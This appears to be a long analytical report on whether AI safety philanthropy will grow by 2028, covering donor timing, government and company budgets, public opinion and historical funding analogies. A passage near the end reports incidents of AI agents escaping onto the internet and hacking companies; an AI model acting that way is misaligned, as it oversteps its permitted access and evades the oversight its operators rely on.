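The expected returns are doubtful. One commenter on Manifund's post joked that anyone who could reliably earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Anthropic was worth about $2tn in early December, so a tenfold rise would take it to $20tn and a hundredfold rise to $200tn, more than the world economy produces in a year. That isn't impossible if AI makes the economy grow explosively, but investors would need to own the right companies and keep their gains.

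### Manifund's reply

Manifund's main objection to waiting is that most of the future donors who expect rapid AI progress already own AI shares, so their wealth would grow just as fast as that of a donor who waits. If a donor's influence depends on their share of all giving, waiting could leave them with much less influence, even if the returns are as high as MacAskill hopes.

In Manifund's example, a donor could provide half of all funding by giving $1bn this year. If the donor instead waited until the money had grown to $10bn, it would be only 1% of the total, because new donors who could have given $100bn a year at today's share prices would by then be giving $1tn a year.

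The growth in share prices doesn't affect this result. Without it, the donor's $1bn would compete with $100bn and still be about 1% of the total. The donor loses influence because so many others have started giving.

Manifund's $100bn a year is too high for this comparison because it is the top of Ransohoff's range for all causes. A donor with $1bn could provide half of this year's funding only in a field about the size of AI safety. The table repeats the calculation with smaller amounts, assuming that AI shares rise tenfold and the other current donors keep giving $1bn a year.

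| New donors' yearly giving at today's share prices | Basis | Everyone else's giving after a tenfold rise | Share of the donor who waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100bn | Manifund's example | About $1tn | 1% |
| $6.84bn | Chuzeville's forecast for AI safety | $69bn | 13% |
| $900m | Break-even | $10bn | 50% |
| $158m | Middle estimate on Manifold, if 21% goes to AI safety | $2.6bn | 79% |

On this measure, Manifund is right if new donors would give AI safety more than about $900m a year at today's prices. If they would give less, the patient donor's share ends up above its current 50%.

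Most rich people give slowly, which is evidence for MacAskill's side, because people who own AI shares but don't give won't reduce other funders' influence. But many of them could be waiting for the same moment. If they all followed MacAskill's advice, they would start giving in the same few years, and each would have less influence than they planned.

Manifund uses a "simple model" in which influence depends only on a donor's share, but other things may matter too. The model works well if each doubling of the field's spending does about as much good as the last. In that case, cheap AI labour wouldn't favour donors who wait, because it would make everyone's money go further. MacAskill's case is stronger if a few donors learn to use AI workers long before the others do.

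### What early money can do that later money can't

Manifund also argues that organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that funders need time to learn which grants succeed. MacAskill partly agrees, since he would fund the best current opportunities, which he puts at "hundreds of millions per year", but he thinks the best use of money today is often to prepare for giving much more later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already prepare the field because they start organisations and give funders practice. Manifund wants more donations now and has suggested that someone give its own regranting programme $100m, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

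MacAskill himself worries that no amount of AI labour will speed up large-scale philanthropy enough if it depends on lessons that people can learn only by trying things in the real world. He and his colleague Tom Davidson also discuss the risk that donors' values will change while they wait. A donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed purpose, but that wouldn't make the foundation spend any of it by 2028.

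Good Ventures has waited before and regretted it in at least one case. In its early years, GiveWell was content to keep total giving within a "5% budget" while it looked for better opportunities. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it chose to wait for more data. Lead permanently harms children's brains, and she called the delay "years we can't get back".

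Mowshowitz objects more strongly than Manifund to saving. A comment under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes his view that by the time patient donors give, people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be winning. If they are winning, he expects "funding will be abundant and the points of highest leverage will be gone". These three cases leave out the possibility that the outcome is still undecided during the intelligence explosion, which is when MacAskill wants to spend.

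Existing funders have the most reason to save if they expect AI shares to rise but doubt that the shares' new owners will give much. If those doubts spread, existing funders could hold back while new donors also give less than expected. Suppose Coefficient cut its AI grants from $1bn to $300m a year, which would fit MacAskill's figure for current opportunities. New donors would then have to give AI safety about $810m in 2028 to keep total funding ahead of inflation.

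## Government and company spending on safety

If existing donors kept giving the same amount and no new ones arrived, governments and companies would have to add $80m to $110m a year in grants by 2028 to keep AI safety funding ahead of inflation. They could easily afford to, but there is little sign in current budgets that they will add that much. Governments spend much of their safety money on their own institutes, and companies spend most of theirs on their own researchers and computers. That spending pays for some of the same work as donations, but it isn't AI safety funding in the narrow sense.

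### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies release them, does its own research and makes some grants. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100m. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120m ($161m), according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would add about $54m a year.

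The US equivalent, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10m for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Coefficient Giving's grant to one nonprofit, Epoch AI, is worth more than twice that each year.

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current budget at $11m and describes a plan to raise it to $28m in fiscal 2027. AI is the only NIST programme that the administration wants to expand, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding.

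Some members of Congress would go further. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20m a year for the centre until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100m, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to approve the spending separately.

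Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending, so another one would probably leave the centre with about $10m.

| Body | Latest figure | Direction | Next decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
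| UK AI Security Institute | Extra £120m, announced October 2026 | Up | Next yearly Budget, probably autumn 2027 |
| US centre at NIST | $10m to $11m in fiscal 2026 | Administration wants $28m | 11 December 2026 |
| All AI work at NIST, including the centre | $56m in fiscal 2026 | Administration wants $73m | 11 December 2026 |
| US National Science Foundation, AI safety grants | About $10m in 2024 | Unclear, as the House and Senate disagree on the agency's budget | 11 December 2026 |

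The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly funds university research. It planned to spend $20m on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, including $5m from the philanthropic funder Coefficient, according to McAleese's overview of the field's funding. House appropriators want to cut the NSF's budget by 20%, while Senate appropriators propose a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). If the NSF spread a 20% cut evenly, AI safety would lose only about $2m a year, based on the 2023–2024 plans.

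NSF also runs a newer programme, AI Forge, with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It funds university-led research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Manifund puts the programme's latest awards at about $1.5m each, so the two agencies would have to make more than 70 such awards a year to provide $110m.

Other governments contribute less grant funding. The EU AI Office mainly enforces the EU's AI Act, so a bigger budget would mostly pay for supervising companies. Canada and Australia have their own AI safety institutes, but their recorded grants so far are small.

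### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the UK institute leads, is one way public money reaches outside researchers. By February 2026 it had raised more than £27m (about $36m) and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If those projects used the whole fund, they would average about £450,000 each. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. The government planned to open a second round last summer.

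Only part of the £27m is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. The public backers include Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UKRI and ARIA. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund contributed too. Manifund already includes both in its table of philanthropic funders, so adding the whole project to that table would count some money twice.

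To provide $80m to $110m a year, governments would have to launch two or three funds of this size every year, using only new money.

### How public money gets cut, renamed or redirected

Congress cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $857m in 2025 to $844m in 2026, and both the administration and House appropriators now want to cut them by about another 14%. AI has escaped cuts so far because the administration favours it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that federal research funding as a whole will probably fall in 2027. Its title suggests that the government is more eager to pay for using AI in science than for checking whether AI is safe.

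The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The centre's purpose has changed too. Under the 2027 budget plan, it would help speed up AI innovation and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. It would also test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and study Chinese models. The tests could reduce severe harm, but promoting American AI has a different aim.

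The centre has also become less independent and less open. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had also been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). More money for the centre won't help outside researchers much if it doesn't publish its results.

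The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It then launched a £5m Challenge Fund focused on national security, with grants of up to £200,000. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund would also support work on "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems", according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The government announced the Alignment Project a few months later, so the new name didn't end alignment research.

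Britain's October package leans further towards security. Its four main security items total £415m, of which £295m, or 71%, is for biological and cyber defence. The largest item is £165m for biosecurity, which may save lives but won't help anyone control an AI system. It includes £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

### What companies spend on their own safety work

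AI companies may spend more on safety than governments do, but outsiders can't tell how much companies spend. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all of that engineer's salary as safety spending, or none of it. Computing power is even harder to divide, because a single training run can make a model both safer and more capable.

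In 2023 McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32m a year on safety, with a range of $19m to $54m. McAleese multiplied the number of safety researchers by their average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits, whose total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times their spending on wages. It was probably too low for the companies, which use far more computing power than the nonprofits. The companies have also grown enormously since the estimate.

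Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the possible scale. It was $17.0bn in the third quarter, or $68bn a year at that rate. Spending 1% of that on safety research would come to $680m a year, between a third and a half of what donors will give to the whole field in 2026.

A company can also drop safety work without outside approval. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

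### What companies give to outside researchers

Leaving aside the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's public benefit fund, companies give away much less than they could afford. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10m through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic alone now takes in $10m of revenue about every 80 minutes. The fund has named no new grantees since December 2025 and appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

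Smaller firms have also started to fund safety research. Mercor, which supplies human experts to help train AI models, has committed $5m. Applicants must be in the US or Britain, and startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's direct competitors.

Companies increasingly give computing power or access to their models instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200m of model credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project. Nvidia's $250m commitment to British research is in computing time. These gifts probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since customer prices normally include a profit margin. A laboratory that already has staff can use them, but a new organisation can't pay salaries with them.

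### The White House agreement on outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. On 3 December they agreed with the White House's AI task force on its first deadlines. By the end of the year, each company should have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

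Auditors' fees aren't AI safety funding in the narrow sense, because the companies are buying a service. The fees could still pay for work that donors support today. If each of the six companies spent $10m a year on audits, the $60m total would equal 3% to 5% of this year's donations. Donors who now pay for tests of AI models could then move some of their money to other work.

But safety nonprofits may get none of the fees if the companies hire large accounting or security firms. The nonprofits could even lose staff, since few people know how to test the most advanced models and the auditors will want to hire them.

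Auditors are also less independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them, because a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. METR already refuses donations from AI companies for a similar reason, and audit fees would raise the same concern.

### What each source pays for

Even if governments and companies matched every dollar that donors withdrew, the money would pay for different work.

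| Source | Mostly pays for | Rarely pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropists | Independent research, training, policy work, new organisations | Computing power on the scale that AI companies use |
| Governments | Model testing, technical standards, university research, cyber and biological defence | Campaigns against government policy |
| AI companies, in-house | Making their own models safer | Arguments for not building those models |
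| AI companies, outside grants | Academic research, model credits | Groups that want binding limits on AI companies |

Grant rules often exclude critics from funding, even when no government or company censors them. AI Forge's latest call, for example, is open only to US universities, so an independent watchdog can't apply. New US guidance also bars grant recipients from using federal money to publish results unless the law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. A researcher with an unwelcome result could still publish it, but might need a donor to cover the cost.

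Some philanthropists avoid pressure from both governments and AI companies. Astralis, for example, refuses money from both, so it can support critics of either without upsetting its donors.

Government and company money can replace only some donations. If philanthropists stopped giving, a university group that studies how AI models work internally might find a public grant or company funding. Groups that campaign for stricter liability laws or investigate how good the government's own tests are probably wouldn't.

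### When public money could exceed philanthropy

Even on generous assumptions, British and American public money falls far short of philanthropy. If the UK institute spent its whole extra £120m in one year, and Congress gave the US centre the $100m Obernolte proposed and funded the rest of NIST's AI work as the administration wants, the total would be about $306m. That is less than a quarter of even the cautious $1.35bn estimate for donations in 2026.

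The gap remains under a broader definition. Britain's full October package is worth around £600m ($800m), according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Even if Britain spent all of it in a single year too, the combined total would be only about $945m.

Governments would find it easier to redirect existing research budgets than to approve large new ones. UKRI has committed £1.6bn to AI over four years, or about $540m a year. If it put a tenth of that into safety, the field would gain $54m a year, about half of the $110m it needs. Public money would exceed philanthropy only if several large countries spent much more than this, perhaps after a serious accident convinced them that AI safety was part of national defence.

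If politicians are slow to support more spending on AI safety, the money might not arrive by 2028. The US fiscal year that covers most of 2028 begins in October 2027, and officials were already working on that budget in June 2026. If an accident in late 2027 changed politicians' minds, the regular budget might not reflect it until October 2028, although Congress could pass emergency spending sooner.

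Governments could cut safety funding more quickly than they increase it. A general cut to research would reduce university grants even if politicians still cared about AI risk, and a new government could close an institute or give it another purpose. Ministers could also keep the budget the same but spend more of it on cyber defence or testing foreign models, which would leave less for alignment research.

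## Whether outside interest in AI risk will last

Many people in AI safety expect outside interest to bring in money even if Anthropic's shareholders give little. They argue that as AI becomes more powerful, more people will worry about it, and donors and governments will respond. Americans are already worried, but so far their worry has led to very few grants.

### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys of randomly chosen people. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The ratio between the two groups rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

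Many Americans also say they worry that future AI could threaten human survival. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% very concerned about this and another 35% somewhat concerned. The 38% is the better measure of serious worry. Roser's conclusion that 73% believe there is such a risk goes too far, because the pollster raised the threat and it is easy to call yourself "somewhat concerned."

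Most Americans want AI companies to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that they have little confidence in either party to manage the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed the companies down.

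Press coverage surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the story rose to the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s website and dozens of politicians called for new rules. Three weeks later, six companies signed the White House safety accord. In October, TIME published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), in which Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160m grant.

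### How concern becomes money

About 100 million American adults are very concerned about human survival, if Quinnipiac's figure is right. If each gave $1 a year, AI safety would gain roughly the $80m to $110m it needs to keep ahead of inflation. But Coefficient, Longview, Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all rely mainly on rich donors, most of whom were interested in AI risk long before September.

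The timing also suggests that public alarm did little to cause this year's boom. Coefficient committed $352m in August, before Coxon resigned, and the OpenAI Foundation announced its resilience programme in March. Britain's extra money for its AI Security Institute came afterwards, in October, but officials may have planned it earlier.

People who worry about AI may want to fund something other than AI safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to take extreme risks seriously, but those worries could equally lead a donor to pay for retraining workers.

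Campaigners with different worries about AI don't always get on. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) describes making the audience at a book talk laugh by asking why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres seem so disconnected.

Public concern could still matter by persuading a few rich people to give. One new donor giving $100m a year would add as much as a million people each giving $100 a year. Newspaper coverage makes the cause seem less strange to potential donors of that size, but a poll of ordinary Americans can't show whether any such donor is about to give.

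### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in a problem often fades before anyone has solved it. He described five stages, which fit AI only partly so far.

| Stage | What happens | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-problem | Experts worry, but most people pay no attention | Until about 2022 |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events frighten people, who also become confident of a quick solution | September 2026 brought the alarm, but little of the confidence |
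| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take away things they like | Just beginning, as politicians weigh slower AI against competition with China |
| Gradual decline | People become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over | Not yet |
| Post-problem | Interest returns now and then, and institutions founded earlier carry on | Not yet |

Downs thought interest was most likely to fade if a problem directly hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people, and stopped being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions, since rogue AI systems have hurt few people directly and many people find AI useful. It is unlikely to meet the third soon.

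Downs expected interest in the environment to last longer than interest in most issues, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone and people could blame a small group of polluters. The conservative blog Power Line recalled this prediction when describing the environmental movement's decline. Like pollution, advanced AI could threaten everyone, and a few companies make it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

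The news media can speed up the decline in interest. Meadows (1995), an environmental scientist, described reporters first exaggerating a danger, then finding doubters and writing about the disagreement. With AI, this shift took less than two weeks. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and on 21 September Franzen (2026) replied to the alarm in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

The cycle has no fixed timetable, so we can't use it to predict whether interest will have faded by 2028. Some money can also outlast attention, such as Coefficient's three-year grant to Epoch AI or shares already in donor-advised funds.

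### Nuclear security: a large funder leaves

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced it would stop funding work to reduce nuclear risks. It was one of the field's two largest private funders, along with the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding at about $47m a year, of which MacArthur gave $15m. On these figures the exit removed about a third of the field's private funding, though some people in effective altruism have said it roughly halved the field's money.

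MacArthur left the field gradually, giving a final $30m over three years. Longview planned to give about $10m a year, so Toma expected a shortfall of only $5m a year after 2023. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Individual groups had more immediate problems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year, according to its director, Tierney.

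Funding had already fallen before the announcement. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists these totals:

| Year | Nuclear grants |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | $45.9m |
| 2017 | $72.9m |
| 2018 | $83.7m |
| 2019 | $49.8m |
| 2020 | $33.5m |
| 2021 | $27.2m |

Multi-year grants probably make the two-thirds drop in funding after 2018 look larger than it was, but funding certainly didn't rise with the danger. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes a rising risk of nuclear use and a "critical role" for civil society in reducing it. The foundation evidently left the field for some reason other than thinking the problem was solved.

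Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than a year after MacArthur's announcement, and nuclear war was back in the news. The new money since then looks small. A group of funders including Longview committed $10.2m in 2025, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that 12 projects received $5.44m in total.

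AI safety depends even more on Coefficient for funding than nuclear security did on MacArthur. The big difference is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is making many people rich who also worry about it, and new donors can come from among them.

### Pandemic preparedness: a disaster isn't always enough

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly increased grants to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. Funding for the main programme fell from about $940m in 2003 to about $675m in 2020, when Covid-19 arrived.

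During the pandemic, Congress approved trillions of dollars of emergency relief. But by 2023, after more than a million American deaths, the preparedness programme's budget had risen only to about $735m, which was worth less than its 2020 budget after inflation. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88bn over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress didn't provide it.

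An AI accident may not bring lasting public money, because a government can spend enormous sums on an emergency and very little on preventing the next one. This applies less to philanthropy, since a donor who worries about AI can keep giving after voters have lost interest.

### Climate: interest and money grow together

In 1995 Meadows complained that journalists discussed the environment on Earth Day and then declared it "a defunct issue". Meadows expected interest to return, and it did. The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate giving, estimated that foundation grants for cutting emissions rose from about $0.9bn in 2015 to over $3bn in 2021, about 22% a year.

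Public concern about climate change and climate philanthropy probably encouraged each other. Jeff Bezos pledged $10bn for climate work in February 2020, after a year of mass school strikes, and foundations also paid for campaigns that kept the issue in the news. But the strikes may have had little to do with Bezos's decision, and climate donors were growing richer for unrelated reasons.

As with climate change, people expect the danger from AI to grow and can blame particular companies for it. Both causes also attract technology billionaires. But scientists can measure global warming each year, while researchers disagree about whether AI has become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

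Interest in climate change may not last either. Koonin (2024), in *As 'Climate Crisis' inches through the 'issue attention' cycle*, argued that the response to climate change since the 2015 Paris Agreement had closely followed Downs's stages. Koonin is a well-known critic of mainstream climate policy, which may influence his reading of the cycle. Still, climate grants grew for at least six years after 2015. If AI safety grants grew for a similar period from 2026, they would keep growing well past 2028.

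### If the disasters don't come

Some of the most alarming AI forecasts will soon be easy to check. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom wennerberg quotes, gives perhaps a 20% chance that AI misalignment will prevent people from living normally within a year. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, as Kaveh (2026) points out in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Many people will remember that date, even though the scenario isn't a firm prediction.

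A year without a disaster shouldn't change a donor's mind much, because Shlegeris himself thinks such a year is 80% likely. Suppose a donor thinks the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. After one year without a disaster, the donor should give the 20% figure a 45% chance of being right. After five, that falls to 26%, but the donor's average estimate of the risk is still about 6% a year, which is a good reason to keep funding safety work.

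The post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares failed AI forecasts to Elon Musk's repeated promises that self-driving Teslas were about a year away. It also warns that AI safety advocates may explain a missed forecast by saying that their own work prevented the disaster. That could be true, but donors would have trouble checking it. A commenter accepted that the movement would lose some credibility, but argued that even a 10% chance of very advanced AI would justify the work.

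A recent forum post describes how the field might look in November 2031 if AI is much more capable, governments still function, and no catastrophe has happened. It predicts that people who now fear a catastrophe within two or three years will start saying five or ten, and then 15. If so, most of the damage to credibility would come after 2028. An earlier post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed reconsidering in 2028 if the world looked much the same.

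If the forecast was wrong because AI progress stalled, AI company shares would probably fall too, so donors could lose both their money and their sense of urgency. If it was wrong because AI kept improving without a disaster, Anthropic's donors could be richer than ever but less convinced that safety needed their money.

Those who expect outside interest to last usually argue that new incidents will keep people worried, and there have been plenty this year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents escaping onto the internet in May and hacking other companies by July. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) adds that Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies.

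More capable systems will probably cause more incidents, so attention could return many times. But the attention an incident gets doesn't depend only on how serious it is. OpenAI disclosed its agents' hacking in July, and press coverage peaked six weeks later, when an employee at another company resigned. People may also get used to incidents that don't affect them.

### Political attacks on donors

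Billionaires who fund campaigns to regulate an industry are an obvious political target, especially if their wealth comes from the same industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would help it. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticised the company's restructuring, partly to learn who funded them.

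More money could provoke more attacks. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that political spending that is too narrow and visible "galvanises opponents" and could "burn the entire issue area". Industry spending has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. Politicians angry about campaign donations could also target the same donors' charities.

So far the US measures that have become law are much milder than the threats.

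| Measure | Status | Likely effect on AI safety grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower tax savings for the richest donors | Law, in force since January 2026 | Small |
| Tax of up to 10% on large foundations' investment income | Passed the House in May 2025, but the Senate dropped it | None now, moderate if Congress revives it |
| Investigations of groups accused of funding political violence | Trump ordered them in September 2025 | Small unless officials target AI safety donors |

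Under the 2025 tax law, a top-rate taxpayer who gives $1m saves at most $350,000 in tax instead of $370,000, so the gift costs about 3% more after tax. Donors also can't deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. Neither change is likely to stop an Anthropic employee from giving if they have already pledged shares and can get a match from the company.

The foundation tax would have cost more. Foundations now pay 1.39% of their investment income in tax, and the House wanted to charge 10% to those with at least $5bn in assets. If Good Ventures earned $500m from investments in a year, its tax would rise from about $7m to $50m. The extra $43m is about 2% of what Coefficient expects to give this year. Even if half of that came out of AI safety grants, Coefficient could make up the loss by spending slightly more of its assets.

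Investigations worry donors more than legislation does because the government can start one without a new law. Even an investigation that finds nothing can cost a charity a lot in legal fees and make its donors cautious. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, accuse the biggest donors of "caution and deference towards the president’s politics". Cautious AI safety donors might move money from policy groups to technical research, which would hurt some organisations without lowering total funding.

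Other causes also need foundations' money. The NonProfit Times' *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (2026) reports that foundations are changing how they support nonprofits under pressure from the Trump administration. A general foundation facing these demands has less to spend on a new interest such as AI. But AI safety gets so little from general foundations that losing that money would barely reduce its funding.

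Whether attacks get worse depends partly on whether AI safety becomes a partisan cause. In the Pew survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* fears that the 2028 presidential primaries will widen the divide and that violence such as the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman will turn people against AI safety.

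### What could reduce grants by 2028

Grants could fall fastest if a large funder decided to leave. When MacArthur began its exit, its nuclear giving immediately fell from about $15m a year to $10m. If Coefficient also cut its $1bn in AI grants by a third, new donors would have to give $410m to $440m in 2028 to keep total funding ahead of inflation.

A federal investigation of a major AI safety donor could also have an effect within months, though it is much less likely than criticism from politicians. A new foundation tax would take longer, because Congress would have to pass it, and it would probably cost AI safety tens of millions of dollars a year. Failed predictions are a greater danger after 2030.

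Fading public interest would hurt government safety budgets first, because elected politicians have the most reason to follow voters. Private grants are better protected until 2028, because most of the donors cared about AI risk before the public did and many have already committed money for several years.

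## Estimating the chance of flat funding and deciding under it

AI safety funding has roughly a 20% chance of being flat in 2028. This estimate depends on several guesses, and slightly more pessimistic ones would raise it to 40%. Donors and organisations have to plan before they know whether funding will be flat, and being wrong would harm some of them much more than others.

### Reinstein's eight gates

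In 2026 Noah Birnbaum, who writes about effective altruism, noticed that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already making funding decisions as if a lot of new money would arrive by about the end of the year. Birnbaum thought they were underrating the view that it wouldn't, and asked for someone to write the strongest case for that view.

The economist David Reinstein responded with a web page and an interactive model. AI wrote nearly all of it, with prompts and corrections from Reinstein, so its structure is more useful than its default numbers. The page describes eight "gates", points where money can get stuck between a share price and a grant that an AI safety group can spend. The first is the lock-up. The model estimates grants mainly by multiplying wealth by four fractions.

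| Fraction | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Realisation | How much of the shares' value is left once the owner can sell |
| Follow-through | How much of the pledged money the donor gives |
| Allocation | How much of the gift goes to AI safety |
| Deployment | How much of that reaches charities by a certain date |

Users can also change the founders' stake, the employees' giving and the amount that grantmakers can handle.

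Michael Dickens, who had already argued that Anthropic's shares could become worthless, agreed with most of the page but found problems in the model. The fifth and seventh of its eight gates seemed to be the same. The eighth, social pressure in the Bay Area to believe in the boom, might explain why people overlook the other gates, but it doesn't itself stop any money.

Overlapping gates make the result too low because they count the same doubt twice. For example, if donors have handed over only 36% of what they pledged because they are slow, applying a low yearly payout to that 36% might count the same delay again.

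The model also had a multiplier for grantmakers' capacity that could go above 1, which makes no sense. If donors offer $1bn, grants are $600m when grantmakers can handle $600m, and still $1bn when they can handle $3bn. Dickens suggested a simple cap in dollars instead.

Dickens thought most of the default numbers were too optimistic, even though the page was meant to make the sceptical case. The model originally estimated grants by the end of 2026, before most lock-ups could have ended. It also assumed that money would move faster than it had at FTX's foundation, where it already moved far faster than normal. Dickens also thought 80% looked very high for the share of wealth that founders had pledged, but this objection was mistaken, because Anthropic's founders did pledge 80%.

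The most important criticism was that single numbers hide how uncertain the answer is. Dickens wanted a range for each input, especially Anthropic's value when the lock-up ends. Reinstein agreed but pointed out that the result depends heavily on whether the inputs are correlated, and later added a version in which they are.

### A worked example

The table below applies the same method to the founders' pledge. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

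| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge at the offer price | $112bn | $112bn | $112bn |
| Value kept | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Follow-through | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Share going to AI safety | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share paid out each year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| New AI safety grants a year | $0.08bn | $0.48bn | $6.0bn |
| Compared with the $1.3bn to $1.9bn given in 2026 | 4% to 6% | 25% to 37% | 3 to 5 times |
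| 2028 total if existing funders still give $1.85bn | $1.93bn | $2.33bn | $7.9bn |

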